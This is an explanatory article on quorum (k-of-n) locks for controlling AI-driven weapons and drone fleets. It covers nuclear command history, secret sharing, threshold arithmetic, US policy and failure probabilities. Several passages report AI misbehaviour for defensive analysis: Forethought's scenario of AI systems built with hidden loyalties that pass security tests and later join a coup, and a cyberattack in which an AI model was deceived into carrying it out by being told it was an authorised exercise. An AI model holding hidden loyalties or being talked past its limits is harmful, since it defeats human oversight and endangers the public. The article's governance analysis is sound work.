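# The always/never dilemma in choosing quorum size for control of automated force

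## What a quorum lock is and the two ways it can fail

A quorum lock is a control that opens only when at least k out of n chosen people or bodies approve. Each of the n is a keyholder, and the rule that k of them must approve is the quorum, written "k of n". Banks and companies use such rules for large payments, and a cheque that needs two signatures is a simple example. The same kind of lock can guard automated force, which means weapons, robots and AI systems that can use or direct violence without soldiers or police carrying out each order. For example, a government might build a drone fleet that cannot arm until five of nine officials have entered their keys.

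The lock can fail in two ways. Blocking happens when a legitimate order does not get k approvals in time, because too many keyholders are dead, out of reach, undecided or opposed. Capture happens when an illegitimate order does get k approvals, through a plot, coercion, deception or stolen keys. Raising k makes capture harder but blocking more likely, so choosing k and n means trading one risk against the other. Nuclear planners have faced this tradeoff since the 1950s, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

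### The always/never dilemma

Peter Feaver, an American political scientist who studies civilian control of the military, gave the problem its usual name, the always/never dilemma. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), write that political leaders early in the nuclear age demanded that nuclear weapons always be available, even after a surprise attack, and never be used by accident or without proper authority. Many steps that served the first demand put the second at risk, and vice versa.

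Both demands are still official American policy. *Nuclear Surety*, a 2020 handbook chapter from the US Department of Defense, states that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never for any other reason. Insiders call this the "always/never rule". It is doubtful that any organisation can fully obey it. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, a post by the blogger Milan, reproduces a passage from *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by Scott Sagan, a historian of nuclear near-accidents. In it, Sagan credits Feaver with the phrase and concludes that political leaders had asked the military for the impossible. Sagan thought the commands had done better than anyone had a right to expect, though worse than the public knew at the time.

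Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, gives an example for each side of the dilemma. A leader who fears a surprise attack can predelegate, giving subordinates advance authority to use the weapons. This speeds up the response, but fewer people have to agree before a warhead is used. A leader who fears a rogue commander can add layers of approval instead, but this slows the response and gives an enemy a better chance of destroying the arsenal or killing the leadership before anyone fires.

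Specialists call the two halves positive and negative control. Positive control is the assurance that force works when the proper authority orders it, and negative control is the assurance that it does not work otherwise. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications), Narang (2019) ties both directly to Feaver's dilemma. The best-known device for negative control is the permissive action link, a coded lock inside the weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code and allows only a limited number of tries. Narang says even these locks only delay a determined holder. The Department of Defense also uses "positive control" to mean keeping hold of the weapons generally, including getting a stolen one back.

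Before such locks existed, negative control could be very weak. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* opens with a report by Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, about an airfield in Germany. An aircraft on the runway carried live nuclear weapons and had a foreign pilot in the cockpit, and the only visible American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When a visiting inspector asked what he would do if the pilot decided to take off, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot. Another visitor told him to shoot the bomb. Kennedy ordered the use of technical devices to tighten control of the roughly 7,000 American weapons in NATO commands.

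A government also has to settle what happens when no orders arrive at all. Narang distinguishes forces that "fail safe", where silence from the leadership leaves the weapons inert, from forces that "fail deadly", where the people holding the weapons can still use them. An ordinary quorum lock fails safe. It counts approvals and nothing else, so a keyholder who has died and a keyholder who objects on principle have exactly the same effect on it. (One could build the opposite, a lock that opens unless enough keyholders object. Silence would then count as consent, and an attacker would profit from cutting the telephone lines.)

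One half of the dilemma is also easier to measure than the other. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a testing instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. The command wants an estimate of the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and do everything needed to act on it. It also grades the radio link between airborne command posts and missile launch sites, where 99% connectivity is satisfactory and anything below 96% is unacceptable. So there are figures for parts of positive control, but planners leave the one for crews and messages out when they calculate weapon reliability, and Hayes concludes that the overall probability of positive control is unknown.

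For the "never" side, the Department of Defense limits the chance of premature detonation to at most one in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million per accident. Those limits cover fires, crashes and lightning, which engineers can imitate on a test bench. But plotters study the lock and attack its weakest point, and engineers can't test a conspiracy a million times, so any estimate of the chance of capture will be less certain than an estimate of the chance of a short circuit.

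Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that elected civilians keep tighter control over nuclear weapons than over any others, and they call the three together a trilemma. For a quorum lock, this third demand concerns who holds the keys. A lock that needs five of nine generals has the same k and n as one that needs five of nine legislators, but only the second puts elected civilians in control.

### Splitting one key among many people

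In 1979 cryptographers described the same dilemma for cryptographic keys as for warheads. A key is a long secret number, and whoever knows it can read the messages or sign the orders it protects. In *Safeguarding Cryptographic Keys* (1979), the mathematician George Blakley pointed out that an owner who makes too many copies of an important key may lose track of one, while an owner who makes too few may lose them all in a disaster. Shamir (1979) described the same problem in *How to Share a Secret*. Keeping a key in a single guarded place protects it from thieves, but the key is lost if the computer breaks down or its keeper dies. Storing copies in several places prevents that loss but gives burglars and traitors more chances to steal the key.

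A single keyholder is vulnerable to both capture and blocking. Vassilev of NIST, the American standards agency, told Security Magazine that individuals can be corrupted and that "they also get sick or go on vacation."

Anderson's chapter traces part of the interest in splitting keys to nuclear planning. In the late 1970s, planners feared that a Soviet strike on the American leadership might leave the arsenal intact but unusable, so they wanted a backup that would let several surviving officers jointly arm a weapon. Chaum notes in *How to Keep a Secret Alive* that his technical report on "partial keys" appeared in print before Blakley's and Shamir's papers. The term "quorum" in this setting comes from Chaum, while Shamir wrote of a "threshold".

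Mechanical locks can enforce a quorum, but badly. Shamir quotes a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five, there must be a padlock that none of them can open. Two different groups can't share a padlock, because together they have at least six members and so must be able to open it. There are 462 ways to pick five people from eleven, so the cabinet needs 462 padlocks. Each scientist must carry a key for every group of five that leaves him or her out, which comes to 252 keys.

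Shamir's replacement for physical locks uses the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. The secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each keyholder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two keyholders can then redraw the line and read off the secret.

A case small enough to check by hand uses arithmetic modulo 17, in which only the remainder after division by 17 counts, so that 17 becomes 0 and 22 becomes 5. Let the secret be 7. The person who sets up the lock picks a slope at random, say 5, which gives the line 7 + 5x. The three keyholders receive its values at x = 1, 2 and 3:

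| Keyholder (x) | 7 + 5x | Share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 17 | 0 |
| 3 | 22 | 5 |

Suppose keyholders 1 and 2 meet. Their line goes from 12 at x = 1 to 0 at x = 2, so its slope is −12, which is 5 modulo 17. One step back from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 12 − 5 = 7, the secret. Keyholders 2 and 3 also find a slope of 5, and two steps back from x = 2 give 0 − 10 = −10, which is 7 modulo 17. For keyholders 1 and 3, the change over two steps is 5 − 12 = −7, which is 10 modulo 17, so they also get a slope of 5 and the secret 7.

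Keyholder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 12; if it were 1, the slope would have to be 11. Each of the 17 possible secrets matches exactly one slope. Since every slope was equally likely at the start, every secret is still equally likely. Shamir used remainders because shares made with ordinary numbers can leak information. For example, a keyholder who held 12 and knew that the slope was positive would know that the secret was below 12.

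A larger quorum uses a curve instead of a line. Three points determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1, so a random polynomial of that degree gives a lock that needs k shares. Real systems also replace 17 with a very large prime, because a number between 0 and 16 is easy to guess.

The key is still vulnerable when the shares are combined, because the machine that combines them briefly holds the complete key. Shamir's proposed cheque-signing device, for example, had to make a temporary copy of the key and then destroy it. With threshold signatures, the keyholders jointly compute a signature on the order from their separate shares, without ever assembling the key. NIST (2026) has called for public submissions of such schemes in its *First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*. This is a real improvement for a lock on weapons because there is no assembled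 key to steal, but it does not change how many keyholders must take part.

Shamir suggested setting n = 2k − 1, which makes k a bare majority. With k = 5 and n = 9, if a fire destroys four shares, the remaining five can still recover the key. If spies then obtain four of those five, they still cannot recover it. Any other quorum among nine holders would protect better against one of these dangers and worse against the other.

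### Why the two protections add up to n + 1

Shamir's suggestion is one case of an identity that holds for every choice of quorum. Suppose each of n keyholders has one key, and k keys are needed to open the lock.

Capture takes k holders. The plotters must win over, force, trick or rob that many, and with k − 1 they have nothing.

Blocking takes enough holders to keep the approvals down to k − 1. If at most k − 1 approve, then at least n − (k − 1) do not, so blocking takes n − k + 1 holders. The sum is

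k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1.

The k cancels, so for a fixed number of keyholders, the number needed for capture and the number needed for blocking always add up to the same total. Raising k by one adds one holder to the number needed for capture and takes one away from the number needed for blocking.

| k, the number of holders needed for capture | Holders needed for blocking, n = 3 | Holders needed for blocking, n = 5 | Holders needed for blocking, n = 9 |
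|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | – | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | – | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | – | – | 4 |
| 7 | – | – | 3 |
| 8 | – | – | 2 |
| 9 | – | – | 1 |

Shamir's rule selects the row in each column where capture and blocking take the same number of keyholders, which gives 2 of 3, 3 of 5 and 5 of 9. There is no such row when n is even. With four keyholders, one takes 2 and the other takes 3, depending on the quorum chosen.

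Better cryptography cannot increase the sum of the two numbers, because the sum depends only on how many keyholders there are. Good engineering can make each key harder to steal and each keyholder easier to reach, which helps a great deal, but it does not change either number. Raising both at once requires adding keyholders. Going from 3 of 5 to 5 of 9 raises each from three to five, so plotters must obtain five keys to misuse the lock, and five keyholders must be unavailable before a legitimate order is blocked. It also gives the plotters four more people to approach and the duty officer four more to track down, so whether the larger lock is safer on balance depends on how likely each keyholder is to fail.

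An equal split is the natural choice only if capture and blocking are about equally bad and about equally likely, and military users have often thought they are not. According to Anderson's chapter, the typical military scheme is two of n, with n large enough that at least two keyholders can still act after combat losses. With nine keyholders, two traitors can open the lock, but eight keyholders must fail before it is blocked. This is reasonable for a backup that officers activate only when they expect to lose their leaders, but dangerous for a lock that is in force every day in peacetime.

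Small quorums carry another danger that the table does not show. If k is no more than half of n, two separate groups can each open the lock. Under a 4-of-9 rule, four keyholders loyal to a president and four loyal to a rival general could each give the same drones a technically valid order. Under a 5-of-9 rule, any two quorums share at least one member, so this could happen only if someone approved both orders.

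The identity also describes the lock only as installed, before any shares are lost or leaked. If two holders in a 5-of-9 lock die and nobody replaces them, capture still takes five, but now three of the survivors can block. Chaum warned early on that after such losses some of the remaining trustees might gain significant power from their ability to prevent recovery of the key, and he worked out how a quorum of the survivors can equip a replacement. A leaked share instead makes capture easier. Thieves who have copied one share need only four more, while blocking still takes five. Shamir proposed issuing fresh shares of the same secret from time to time, so that thieves could not combine old stolen shares with new ones.

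Finally, n is the number of keys, and one person may hold several. Shamir describes a company in which signing a cheque takes three shares, and the president has three, each vice-president two and each other executive one. Any three executives can sign, and so can the president alone. The president could therefore commit fraud without an accomplice, even though the rule is "three of n".

### Why the count matters more for machines

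On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war had started and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. As Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* tells the story, the three senior officers on board all had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. In the terms of the table this was a 3-of-3 quorum, where one holder is enough to block. (Had the order been legitimate and necessary, one holder would also have been enough.)

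People outside any formal quorum can also act as a safeguard by using their own judgment. In 1983 a new Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant-colonel in command at the warning bunker, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and correctly treated the report as a false alarm.

An army of people has many such points. An illegitimate order to attack a parliament needs officers to pass it on, drivers to move the troops and soldiers to shoot, and each of them can refuse, stall or warn somebody. Rulers therefore have to work to keep their armies loyal. In *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), McMahon and Slantchev model a ruler who needs an army strong enough to meet a threat but fears that the same army will turn disloyal. In their model, a ruler who knows how severe the threat is can always secure the army's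 loyalty by combining benefits that make loyalty worth more to the soldiers with constraints that hinder their ability to fight.

When a quorum lock controls a fully automated force, the drones fly once k keys are in, and no sergeant has to be persuaded. A plot therefore needs only k people, whereas in a human army k is the minimum, because everyone further down the chain is an extra obstacle. This is the main reason to take the arithmetic seriously here, and it is part of the case for proposals to distribute control of military AI among several keyholders.

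The same loss of slack affects blocking. Human troops who lose contact with headquarters can still decide to defend themselves. This worried Kennedy's advisers, who imagined a local commander convinced that Washington would approve a nuclear strike if it knew how bad things were. Machines behind a working quorum lock cannot act without authorization, whether acting would help or do harm. If n − k + 1 keyholders are dead or cut off, the force cannot respond to an invasion.

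It is hard to say how much protection human refusal gives. Arkhipov and Petrov are famous partly because their cases were unusual, and two cases are too few to show how often people refuse. Soldiers in many countries have carried out coups and massacres on command. A machine force also still depends on technicians to maintain, refuel and update it, and they can deliberately work slowly. But such delays take days or weeks to have an effect, and an armed drone can finish its task in minutes.

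## Deciding which acts need the quorum

A rule such as "five of nine" is incomplete until it specifies what the five are approving. The same nine officials could hold a lock on every shot a drone fires, or on the drone's yearly software update. Both locks have the same k and n, but they guard against different dangers and give the officials very different amounts of time to decide. The act therefore has to be chosen before k, because a sensible choice of k depends on how much harm blocking or capture would do, and nobody can estimate that harm without knowing the act.

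A safeguard can be placed on the wrong act, as happened in the 2003 Iraq war. After an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, the US Army had crews keep their launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch without a deliberate human step. According to a paper on human control of weapons by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, a tactical director then ordered the launchers back to "ready", meaning only to prepare, and the system automatically engaged a second friendly aircraft. A quorum on the order to fire would not have helped, because the change to "ready" released the missile without anyone giving that order.

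### Seven acts a quorum could guard

The table compares seven candidates for a large drone force. The times and costs are rough judgements and would differ from country to country.

| Act behind the lock | Time to decide | What blocking costs | What capture costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shot | Seconds | A target escapes, or an incoming missile hits | One unlawful strike |
| Each mission | Minutes to hours | One operation fails, and troops who relied on it may die | One unlawful raid, which could kill a country's leaders |
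| A class of targets | Days | Drones cannot attack a new type of enemy equipment | Drones treat, say, police cars as targets until someone reverses the change |
| An area and period of operation | Hours to days | The fleet stays grounded there | Free use of the fleet there until the period ends |
| Use inside the country | Hours in an invasion, days otherwise | Human troops and police must cope alone | A coup |
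| Loading or changing the AI model | Weeks, or hours for an urgent repair | The fleet keeps a model with known faults | Every machine may obey the plotters, perhaps for good |
| Changing k or the list of keyholders | Weeks, or days after several deaths | Nobody can replace dead or disloyal keyholders | Control of every other lock |

The acts that would be more dangerous if captured are mostly those that keyholders have longer to decide on. Fortunately, this fits a quorum, which is slow and so suits a change of model, which can usually wait a week, much better than a shot, which can't wait a minute.

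Use inside the country is a difficult case because capture there could end a democracy, yet an invasion may leave only hours to respond. A government can reduce this problem by exempting some defences from the quorum. For example, interceptors that can only hit incoming missiles are of little use to someone who wants to seize a parliament, so they can stay switched on while the keyholders confer about the rest. Urgent repairs to the model raise a similar difficulty. If an enemy finds a way to blind the drones, engineers may need to change the software the same day, but a plotter will also describe a malicious update as an urgent repair.

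The model needs its own lock because a corrupted model can defeat all the locks on missions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes how the head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. Those systems would pass the loyalty on to their successors, until some of them ran military robots that passed every security test and later took part in a coup. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of a model, a short number computed from its contents, straight after training and storing it in several safe places. A quorum could approve one fingerprint, and the drones would load only a model that matched it. A match would show that nobody had altered the model since the approval, but the keyholders would still depend on an earlier audit to find any loyalty hidden in it during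 training.

Changing k or the list of keyholders is the most valuable act in the table to a plotter, though it may look like routine administration. Someone who can replace five of nine keyholders with friends can then open a 5-of-9 lock by the proper procedure. This act therefore needs at least as much protection as the most dangerous act the same keyholders control, because otherwise a plotter could use it to get around the stronger protection.

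A plot can also be split into steps that look harmless. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, warns that a control which checks each action separately can miss harm that lies in the sequence. A general might move drones to a base near the capital for an exercise, fuel them for a second reason and load ammunition for a third. Each order could pass as routine. The quorum must therefore be required for a step that the plotters cannot avoid, such as arming the drones anywhere inside the border.

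### Why a quorum cannot approve every shot

The top row of the table is unworkable for a large force because the keyholders could not keep up with the approvals. Suppose 1,000 drones each engage one target an hour. That makes 24,000 engagements a day, which need 120,000 approvals under a 5-of-9 rule. If the nine keyholders share the work evenly, each must give about 13,300 approvals a day, or one every six and a half seconds around the clock. Even at a hundredth of that rate of engagement, each keyholder would have to judge a case about every eleven minutes, day and night, and every drone would have to wait for five approvals before engaging.

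Missile defence leaves even less time. Americans for Responsible Innovation report that the operator in the Tornado accident had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. Five officials could not read the alert in that time, let alone sign anything. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in 2024 that he no longer thought it possible to keep a human "in the loop" (required to approve) for every autonomous decision. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the remark as a sign that the department's approach had shifted.

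Martell's point still allows for human approval of individual targets in some cases. Paul Scharre, an autonomous weapons analyst quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that in many applications a person could authorise each target without much delay, since the weapon flies itself once it has permission. But Scharre has a single operator in mind. One alert operator is far easier to arrange than five approvals from nine senior officials, so where a government wants human approval for each shot, the operator will have to give it and the quorum will have to make higher-level decisions.

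### What a standing permission gives away

The practical alternative is a standing permission. The quorum approves a range of acts in advance, and a commander then uses the force within that range without asking again. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes the usual limits as a geographical area, certain categories of military objective and a period of time. The essay argues that commanders who set such limits can have more effect than operators who try to intervene at the last moment. Operators tire, trust the machine too much and often cannot keep up with it.

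This is a good argument for setting limits early, but approving operations in advance weakens the quorum. Once five of nine keyholders have approved a month of operations along a border, the officer in charge needs nobody's approval for any particular strike there, so k has fallen to one within that permission. Someone who wants to misuse the drones can capture that officer or the console instead of five keyholders. Only the permission's limits still protect against misuse, so a wide permission can undo the benefit of a high k.

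The keyholders also have to rely on a forecast, because when they grant the permission they don't know who will be walking through the area three weeks later. Just Security's essay concedes that commanders rarely have complete knowledge of how a system will perform or how its surroundings may change, and the keyholders will usually know less than the commanders.

It can also be unclear which acts a permission covers. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, discusses a planned unmanned aircraft that flies alongside a piloted fighter and takes general directions from its pilot. If the unmanned aircraft temporarily leaves its assigned task to deal with a threat to the pilot, whether a human has approved that action depends on how the task is described. A quorum would face the same question. Permission for "the mission and necessary self-defence" may cover almost anything, while permission to attack only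 one named target may bar the drone from saving the pilot's life.

How long a permission lasts affects both kinds of failure. A force that operates all year needs 52 approvals if each permission lasts a week, but only about four if each lasts 90 days, and every renewal is another chance for the force to be blocked. But with 90-day permissions, a commander who turns disloyal on the second day has 88 more days before the keyholders must be asked again. At the extreme, a single approval leaves the model usable permanently, and the quorum has only one chance to refuse.

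None of these limits helps if someone can persuade the AI system to ignore them. Oktenli cites a cyberattack on roughly thirty organisations, disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers got an AI model to carry out most of the attack by telling it that the work was an authorised defensive exercise. Oktenli proposes putting the permission check outside the model, ideally in hardware the model does not control. A quorum lock is well suited to this because a deceived model still cannot produce the missing signatures.

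### When a permission lapses or contact fails

A permission may run out before the keyholders renew it, or the drones may lose radio contact while it is still in force. For each case, designers have to decide in advance whether the drones stop, which favours "never", or continue, which favours "always".

Oktenli argues that before a high-stakes action, the machine should wait for a fixed period and abort if authorisation does not arrive, so that it never takes an irreversible action before getting approval. But an enemy can cut the communications link on purpose. Americans for Responsible Innovation call the loss of communications the strongest military case for autonomy, because autonomy can then determine whether a drone completes its mission or becomes useless. The group also points out that mistakes are most dangerous at that point, since nobody can call the weapon back.

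What the drones do when they lose contact determines who gains from jamming the radio. If they stop, an invader can ground the fleet without reaching any keyholder, so the number of keyholders needed to block an action no longer matters. If they continue, a plotter who has obtained one permission can jam the radio to stop the keyholders from withdrawing it.

Stopping can even help a coup. In *46*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan interviewed Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report. Davidson argued that plotters might need only about 10% of an automated force to be secretly loyal to them, provided that the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. That 10% would seize the key buildings, nobody would resist, and the new regime would seem already in place. The 10% is an illustration rather than an estimate. His reasoning draws on research on human coups, which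 often succeed by convincing everyone that the matter is already settled. A government that chooses "stop" therefore also needs a way for loyal keyholders to start the other 90% quickly.

Losing contact and running out of permission do not need the same default. A drone that loses contact could carry on within its existing permission and stop when that permission runs out. An onboard clock is enough to enforce this without a radio link, though the designers must protect it from tampering. Under this rule, a six-hour permission lets the fleet fight through six hours of jamming and gives a plotter at most six hours of use. Inside the country, where capture would do the most harm, it makes more sense to stop in both cases. "Stop" also needs a precise meaning for each machine, because a surveillance drone can land, but a ship whose missile defences switch off during an attack may sink.

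### Sharing command or setting a legal minimum

In the same report, Forethought proposed that no single person should be able to control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Orders should either pass through several officials in the normal chain of command or need approval from several high-ranking officials, possibly with judges able to veto them.

A chain of four officials works as a 4-of-4 quorum, because each must pass the order on and any one can block it. But the official at the top can often dismiss a subordinate who refuses, so the chain is easier to capture than a 4-of-4 quorum of independent officials. A panel of officials who do not command one another avoids that problem, and its k can be lower than n, so that one absence does not block everything. Giving a judge a veto makes capture harder still, but it also adds one more person who can block a legitimate order alone.

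Forethought's main reason is that automation removes the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. In the report's scenario, a head of state pushes for military robots to obey the commander-in-chief while a rival power is threatening and the armed forces are in a hurry. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. Davidson told Filan that current American law might allow robots that simply follow the president's instructions.

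The report describes its recommendations as preliminary and says many of its rules would be hard to design and put into practice. Forethought warns that overly cautious rules could greatly reduce productivity, which would make governments less willing to adopt them and give a power-seeking leader an excuse to remove them. It also accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections on the way to seizing power. This is a reason to require a quorum for as few acts as possible, since a rule that delays routine work every day will turn people against it long before any coup.

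Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University, object to approval at the moment of action. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they argue that by the time a person is asked to approve a strike, an AI system may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving a narrow set of options. Approving every earlier step would give up the speed that makes the system useful. They would instead write the commander's intentions into the software as constraints and weights that shape all its decisions.

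This objection is strong against a quorum on each strike but much weaker against a quorum on areas, target classes and models, because keyholders approve those before the software has narrowed anything. The objection returns if an AI system drafts the permissions that the keyholders sign. If the constraints and weights in Annett and Giordano's own proposal direct the force, then anyone who can edit them commands it, so changing them should require the same quorum as changing the model. Annett and Giordano offer a formula for how the weights would shape behaviour, but no trial of a working system.

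DiNapoli reaches a similar position from the legal side. He argues that "human in the loop" sets no standard for how much a person must contribute, and that it encourages policymakers to add a human at the end and ignore the choices made earlier. He wants the Pentagon to require meaningful human control of targeting, established by different means at several stages of development and use.

Americans for Responsible Innovation disagrees about the final moment and wants Congress to protect it by law. Its proposal would give a person at least five seconds to decide before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt. The group says that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that they keep gaining understanding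 until about seven. The research it cites includes a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars.

Five seconds looks too short, because the same paper concludes from the Patriot accidents that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot really understand and override a recommendation. It describes five seconds as a bare minimum and says that operators also need training and well-designed screens. The proposal also serves a different purpose from a quorum. It might help one operator catch a mistaken target, but it would do nothing about an operator who is part of the plot, and no quorum could meet in five seconds.

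### What American rules require now

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, as an article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, points out.

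The directive requires something close to a quorum for approving a weapon system, but not for using it. Three officials must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three must approve again before the military fields the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. Both are 3-of-3 rules, so any one official can block approval. A fielded weapon needs new approvals if a change to its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings takes it beyond what the officials approved, which partly covers the "changing the model" row of the table.

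The exemptions are for weapons that must act quickly. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks do not need the senior review, as long as an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets. The directive also makes stopping the default when an engagement goes off course. A weapon that cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or get further instructions from the operator. But once the officials have approved a weapon, the directive sets no minimum number of people who must agree to send it on a mission.

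According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a legal commentary on the yearly defence authorisation acts, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the three approvals in cases of urgent military need if any of the approving officials asks. The deputy secretary and one approving official can then do what normally takes three people.

Congress has responded by asking for information. As Basumallik and colleagues recount, the act for fiscal year 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and the act for 2025 requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days of a waiver, including the reasons, the weapon and how long the waiver should last. These rules make abuse easier to spot, but they don't make Congress a keyholder, because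 a committee that learns of a waiver four weeks later cannot withhold its approval.

A Senate draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would go further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would require operator supervision, a means to intervene or shut a weapon down, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how each system selects targets. It would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Parts of the text come from a bill that Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate). On 23 July, the Senate withdrew a motion to take up the defence bill (BillTrack50, 2026). The requirements that the Arms Control Association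 lists would give the operator more control, but none of them requires several people to approve an order.

Domestic use, the most dangerous category for a democracy, has had the weakest policy coverage. The 2023 directive binds only the Department of Defense. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objected that the directive left out the CIA and that no government-wide policy covered autonomous weapons in policing or border control. The Senate draft would address part of this gap. It would ban the use of AI and autonomous technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

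The headline refers to a contract dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Anthropic wanted to keep certain safety limits on the use of its model, while the Pentagon wanted the model's full capabilities. A developer in that position is like a keyholder who can block an action but not approve one, and who appears on no official list. Forethought favours contracts that let both companies and governments veto especially dangerous deployments. Such contracts have the usual drawback that a company could refuse to support a legitimate war as well as a coup.

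Meanwhile the Pentagon is bringing its drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that plans a single headquarters under a four-star officer, to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Such a command needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo adds that without legislation the defense secretary can delegate existing authorities. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns how many people must approve the new command's orders.

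## Calculating k when keyholders fail independently

A relay is an electrically operated switch that can fail by staying open when it should close or by closing when it should stay open. An engineer who builds a circuit from nine unreliable relays has to decide how many must close before the circuit counts as closed. Choosing k for a quorum lock is the same problem, with keyholders in place of relays. *Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error*, an operations research paper, treats relay circuits and juries together. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, applied the same mathematics to committees that must accept good projects and reject bad ones.

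Ben-Dov (1980) found the best k when both kinds of failure are equally harmful and both kinds of command are equally common, conditions that rarely hold for a lock on weapons. Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, derived a formula that allows for unequal harms and frequencies and can be worked out on a calculator.

Sah assumes that all keyholders are equally reliable and that they fail independently, meaning that one keyholder's failure doesn't change the probability that another will fail. Real keyholders often fail together, which the next section covers.

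### The two failure probabilities

Let q1 be the chance that a keyholder fails to approve a legitimate order in time. Each keyholder then approves with probability 1 − q1, and the chance that exactly j of the n approve is

C(n, j) × (1 − q1)^j × q1^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people from n. The lock blocks the order if fewer than k approve, so the chance of blocking is the sum of this expression over j = 0, 1, …, k − 1.

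Let q2 be the chance that a keyholder's key approves an illegitimate order, whether or not the holder wants it to. The chance of capture is the sum of

C(n, j) × q2^j × (1 − q2)^(n − j)

over j = k, k + 1, …, n.

In an invented example, each of nine keyholders has probability q1 = 0.10 of failing to approve a legitimate order and q2 = 0.05 of approving an illegitimate one. A 5-of-9 lock blocks a legitimate order when five or more holders fail to approve it. There are 126 ways to pick five people from nine, so the chance that exactly five fail is 126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, or 0.083%. Adding the chances of six to nine failures brings the total to 0.089%. Capture requires five or more holders to approve an illegitimate order. The chance that exactly five do so is 126 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁴, or 0.0032%, and adding the chances for larger groups brings the total to 0.0033%.

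To compare the two risks, Sah uses the stakes ratio β, which is the ratio of the harm from one capture to the harm from one blocked order, multiplied by the number of illegitimate orders per legitimate order. If one illegitimate order arises for every 50 legitimate ones, and one capture does as much harm as 5,000 blocked orders, then β = 5,000 ÷ 50 = 100.

The best k minimises the chance of blocking plus β times the chance of capture. The last three columns of the table give this total, scaled so that a lock that never opens scores 100.

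| k of 9 | Legitimate orders blocked | Illegitimate orders passed | Total cost, β = 1 | Total cost, β = 100 | Total cost, β = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0064% | 1 in 1,600 | **0.071** | 6.4 | 643 |
| 5 | 0.089% | 1 in 30,000 | 0.092 | **0.42** | 33 |
| 6 | 0.83% | 1 in 870,000 | 0.83 | 0.84 | **2.0** |
| 7 | 5.3% | 1 in 39 million | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 22.5% | 1 in 3 billion | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
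| 9 | 61.3% | 1 in 512 billion | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.3 |

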